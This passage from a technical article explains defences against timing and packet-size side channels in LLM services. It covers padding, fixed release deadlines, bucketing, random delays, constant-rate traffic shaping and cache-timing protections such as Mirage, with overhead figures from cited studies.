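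Leaving out the explanation is more dependable if the model answers without hidden reasoning, but the developer loses the explanation's benefits. As a compromise, if a classifier names the class first, the service can return the class as soon as the model generates it and let the model finish the explanation for the service's own records. The user's waiting time then no longer depends on the explanation, though the service still has to pad the class name.

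### Delaying every answer to the longest expected time

The second connection, between token count and response time, is easier to break in a finished system because doing so doesn't require changing the model. Zhang and colleagues calculated the overhead of making every translation take as long, and have as many bytes, as one in the language with the highest average.

| Model | Extra response time | Extra output bytes | Language with the most bytes |
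|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 93% | 67% | Russian |
| M2M100 and MBart50 | about 13% | 108% | Hindi |

Protecting Tower is slow because Korean needs about twice as many tokens as the model's other languages. Token counts differ less between languages with the vocabularies of M2M100 and MBart50, so there is less to hide. These two models need more byte padding because they also translate into Hindi.

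These figures probably understate the delay needed for full protection, because they use each language's average. A service can delay an answer but can't make it finish sooner, so a longer-than-average Korean translation would still miss the deadline and stand out. Covering nearly all answers requires a later deadline.

The deadline can vary between requests. Zhang, Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (2011) that a system can base its timing on any public information. The length of the input is public here, so a translation service can set a short deadline for a sentence and a longer one for a page.

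This works best for narrow tasks, where the length of the input largely determines the length of the answer. A general chatbot might answer the same short question with 50 tokens or 2,000. At 20 milliseconds per token, a user who needed the shorter answer would wait the 40 seconds that the longer one takes, instead of one second. Hidden reasoning widens the range further.

#### Protecting some languages and not others

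A service could save time by delaying answers to a few different deadlines instead of one. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) treats this as an optimisation problem. It starts from groups of secrets that produce the same timing and adds delays to merge some of them, aiming to leave the attacker with at least a chosen amount of uncertainty while keeping the slowdown below a chosen limit. Finding the best fixed assignment is NP-hard in general, but nine languages can be divided into groups in only 21,147 ways, so a computer can check them all.

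Delaying all nine of Tower's target languages to the level of Korean would add 96% on average, according to the token counts of Petrov and colleagues. This is close to the 93% that Zhang and colleagues report. If the service left Korean alone and delayed the other eight to the level of Chinese, the average would fall to about 27%, but response times would then identify every Korean translation. The average leak would be small, but Korean speakers would get no protection, which is hard to justify if the purpose is to hide a user's nationality.

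#### Waiting or generating filler

The service can hold a finished answer back until a fixed deadline, or it can make the model continue with filler tokens up to a fixed number. Holding the answer back makes the user wait but leaves the graphics processor free for other requests. However, the deadline has to allow for a busy server. A deadline of 2.4 seconds is enough for 120 tokens at 20 milliseconds each, but only for 60 if the server slows to 40 milliseconds per token. Longer answers would then miss the deadline, and their response times would reveal their length.

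Filler tokens keep the count equal at any speed, but the operator pays for the computing time they use. Sun and Xiao mention settings that fix the output length this way in *Where the Savings Go* (2026), a study of cache timing attacks. The operator sets a maximum number of tokens and configures the software to ignore the model's signal that its answer is complete.

Filler may also be necessary when the attacker is another customer of the service. Sun and Xiao show that when a server skips some work, requests waiting behind that work finish earlier. The processor also stops working on an answer once it is finished, even if the service hasn't sent it yet, so other customers' requests might speed up slightly. Nobody appears to have tested whether this speedup reveals the token count.

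### Why the service has to hide the length as well

Only delaying the response leaves the size of the encrypted answer visible, and on Tower the byte ratio alone gave the attack a success rate of about 70%.

Padding every translation to the same number of bytes isn't enough on its own either. The observer could no longer calculate the byte ratio or the token density, but could still compare the response time with the length of the request. Tower would take about twice as long to translate the same input into Korean as into most other languages.

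On Tower, Korean translations have the most tokens and Russian ones the most bytes, so the service has to delay Russian translations and add bytes to Korean ones. Users would notice a 93% delay, but 67% padding would bring a 246-byte translation to only about 410 bytes, which is trivial on a modern connection.

If the service compresses its answers, it has to add the padding afterwards. Otherwise compression would shrink a long run of identical filler characters to almost nothing, and the original differences in size would reappear.

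### Releasing answers at fixed times

A service can use several fixed release times instead of one deadline, and send each answer at the next release time after it is ready. Security researchers call this bucketing. With k possible release times, an observer of a single answer sees one of only k outcomes, so the timing can carry at most log₂ k bits. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

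Suppose five answers take 1.3, 1.7, 2.4, 3.1 and 5.5 seconds to generate, an average of 2.8 seconds, and no answer takes more than eight. If the service released answers only at 2, 4 and 8 seconds, it would send these five after 2, 2, 4, 4 and 8 seconds, adding delays of 0.7, 0.3, 1.6, 0.9 and 2.5 seconds. The table compares this schedule with a release every second and with a single release at eight seconds.

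| Release times | Most that one answer's timing can reveal | Average added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every second from 1 to 8 | 3 bits | 0.6 seconds (21%) |
| 2, 4 and 8 seconds | 1.6 bits | 1.2 seconds (43%) |
| 8 seconds only | 0 bits | 5.2 seconds (186%) |

Even within this limit, two release times could completely reveal a verdict of "offensive" or "not offensive", because it contains at most one bit. If inoffensive posts usually took 1.8 seconds and offensive ones 2.2, a release at two seconds would separate the classes almost perfectly, while moving that release to three seconds would make them indistinguishable.

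The limit on how much release times can leak grows with each answer observed. With three possible release times, each translation can leak up to about 1.6 bits, so 50 translations can leak up to about 79. Identifying one of nine equally likely languages takes only 3.2 bits, so the limit no longer guarantees that the language stays hidden, although the actual leak may be far smaller. An observer could compare how often each release time occurs with the pattern for each language. To remove the timing signal however many answers the observer sees, a defence must use a single release time or one that depends only on public information.

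*Predictive mitigation* is a more flexible version of the same idea. In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) describe a component that sits between the program and the outside world and delays each output. It predicts a schedule from the program's past behaviour and releases outputs on that schedule. As long as every answer is ready in time, an observer sees only the schedule. A late answer forces the component to revise the schedule, which leaks some information. The operator can set any limit on the leakage, but stricter limits reduce performance more.

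However, *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* found that existing techniques were not both secure and efficient on small test programs when the attacker could observe how a secret affected timing across many public inputs. An observer of a language model is in a similar position because each request has a different length.

Real computers also don't release data at exactly the scheduled moment. *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems* found that the boundaries between release times were blurred. This made bucketing less effective, though it still reduced the leak considerably.

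### Why random delays are a poor bargain

A random delay needs no deadline, but an attacker can average it out. Suppose a service delays each answer by a random time between zero and two seconds. The attacker can measure the average delay of one second during profiling and subtract it. The delay has a standard deviation of 0.58 seconds for a single answer, but averaging 50 answers reduces the error by a factor of √50, to 0.08 seconds. At 20 milliseconds per token, that is about four tokens.

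Random delays work better if the attacker can time only one answer, as in classification. Suppose a model takes 1.2 seconds on average to explain one verdict and 1.8 seconds to explain the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds in each class. Without a defence, the attacker guesses the verdict correctly about 84% of the time. A random delay of up to two seconds reduces this to about 65%.

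A fixed deadline would work much better and add slightly less waiting. If the service held every answer until 2.4 seconds had passed, it would add 0.9 seconds on average, and response times would differ only for the roughly 2% of longer explanations that missed the deadline. Random delays would have to range up to six seconds, or three on average, to get the attacker down to 55%.

Sun and Xiao measured a similar overhead for defending against cache timing attacks. They express the attacker's success as an advantage, which is the probability that the attacker reports a text as stored when it is, minus the probability that the attacker does so when it isn't. An advantage of 0.1 corresponds to 55% accuracy when both cases are equally common. Reducing the advantage to that level on an idle server required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response, 9 to 16 times the timing difference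 they had to hide. Random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, which had been sufficient against a different attack in an earlier simulation, left the advantage above 0.98.

### Padding and shaping a streamed answer

Padding each packet of a streamed answer hides the lengths of individual tokens but not the number of packets or the duration of the stream. If a service pads all 60 packets of an answer to 300 bytes, an observer can still count the packets and time the first and last. Random padding also leaves the count and duration visible. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) formalises this distinction by treating packet size, direction and timing as separate mechanisms. Padding changes size but not direction or timing, and delaying packets does not change their size. This fits the tests by McDonald and Bar Or, in which random padding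 made topics harder to recognise but did not prevent recognition.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* concludes that a defence has to reshape the whole traffic pattern, because attacks can switch from one feature to another. The paper also tests two lighter measures against an attack that identified which model had answered. Adding instructions before and after the user's prompt lowered the attack's accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the temperature lowered it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. The attacker had learned from traffic without these changes, and would probably do better after profiling the service with them in place.

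The most thorough way to reshape traffic is to send it at a constant rate. Suppose a service sends a 200-byte packet every 50 milliseconds for eight seconds after each request, and fills the packets with text when it has some and with padding when it doesn't. Every answer then consists of 160 packets and 32,000 bytes. The user's program discards the padding and can show each word almost as soon as the model generates it. The main drawback is the extra bandwidth. Answers that take longer than eight seconds would need a second block of packets, which would reveal that they were long. The timing of the user's next request might also hint at the answer's length, since people tend to reply sooner to short answers.

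*NetShaper* (2023) offers a compromise between constant traffic and no protection. It shapes traffic using differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn. Roughly, for any two answers within the range the system protects, the probability of any observed pattern may differ by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more padding or delay, and the operator can choose the balance. The protection weakens as an observer collects more traffic about the same secret, because the ε values for separate observations add up.

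### Why a cache hit is cheaper to hide

Some recent defences hide timing with much less overhead, but they protect different information. For example, Yan and Zhang designed Mirage (November 2026) against cache timing attacks, in which a faster first token shows that the service still has stored results from the beginning of someone else's prompt.

Mirage relies on the fact that such an attacker has to try many different continuations of the same beginning. It works as follows:

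1. It keeps a score for each sensitive beginning and raises the score whenever a user tries a new continuation. The score falls again over time.
2. With the default settings, the first new continuation passes without delay. A second one soon afterwards triggers protection.
3. Mirage then holds the first token until nearly all requests without stored results would have produced theirs. It estimates this time from recent requests, taking the length of the prompt into account.
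4. It delays every later token by the same amount, so that the held tokens don't all arrive in a burst.

In a test on Llama 3 8B, the median time to first token was 149 milliseconds without protection and 417 when the service delayed every sensitive request. With Mirage, the median was 150 milliseconds for an ordinary first request and 418 during an attack. On a larger DeepSeek model, one attack's success rate fell from 92.4% to 0.2%.

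Mirage doesn't hide the output token count, and Yan and Zhang say that this leak is outside its scope. Mirage shifts all the tokens by the same amount, so the time between the first and the last doesn't change.

Hiding the total length requires longer delays because the time differences are larger. Mirage has to hide only the time saved in prefill, which was about 270 milliseconds in the test, while decode time can vary by several seconds, or by a minute with hidden reasoning. Mirage can also wait for signs of an attack before it slows anyone down. A network observer sends no suspicious requests, so a service that wants to hide its token counts from one has to delay every answer.

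Disguising response times may not fully solve even the easier problem of hiding when a server reuses stored results. Sun and Xiao found that when a server does this for one request, every request queued behind it finishes earlier. On an otherwise idle server, reusing 1,024 tokens made 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. Attackers could detect this by timing their own requests, even if the service had disguised the timing of the original response. Mirage probably has the same weakness, because it lets the processor move on to other work immediately.

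### What providers document

Most of the protections that providers document concern caches and packet sizes. According to Sun and Xiao, commercial services keep stored prompts separate for each organisation, workspace or account. The company Fireworks and the developers of vLLM give timing attacks as the reason. vLLM also lets an operator add a secret value, or salt, to each request, so only requests with the same salt can share stored results.

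Neither these measures nor the random padding that OpenAI and Microsoft add to streamed answers hides the total response time. Sun and Xiao state that their guarantee for separate caches applies only if the victim's output lengths are fixed, because otherwise the victim's own traffic can reveal the secret. An operator can stop sharing caches at some loss of speed, but can't switch off token-by-token generation, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

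A developer who builds on a commercial model can delay and pad the answers that the application sends to its users, but an observer could still time the original answers on the connection between the application and the model provider. That connection usually carries many users' requests, which makes it harder to link an answer to a person. An application with only one active user would offer little of this protection.
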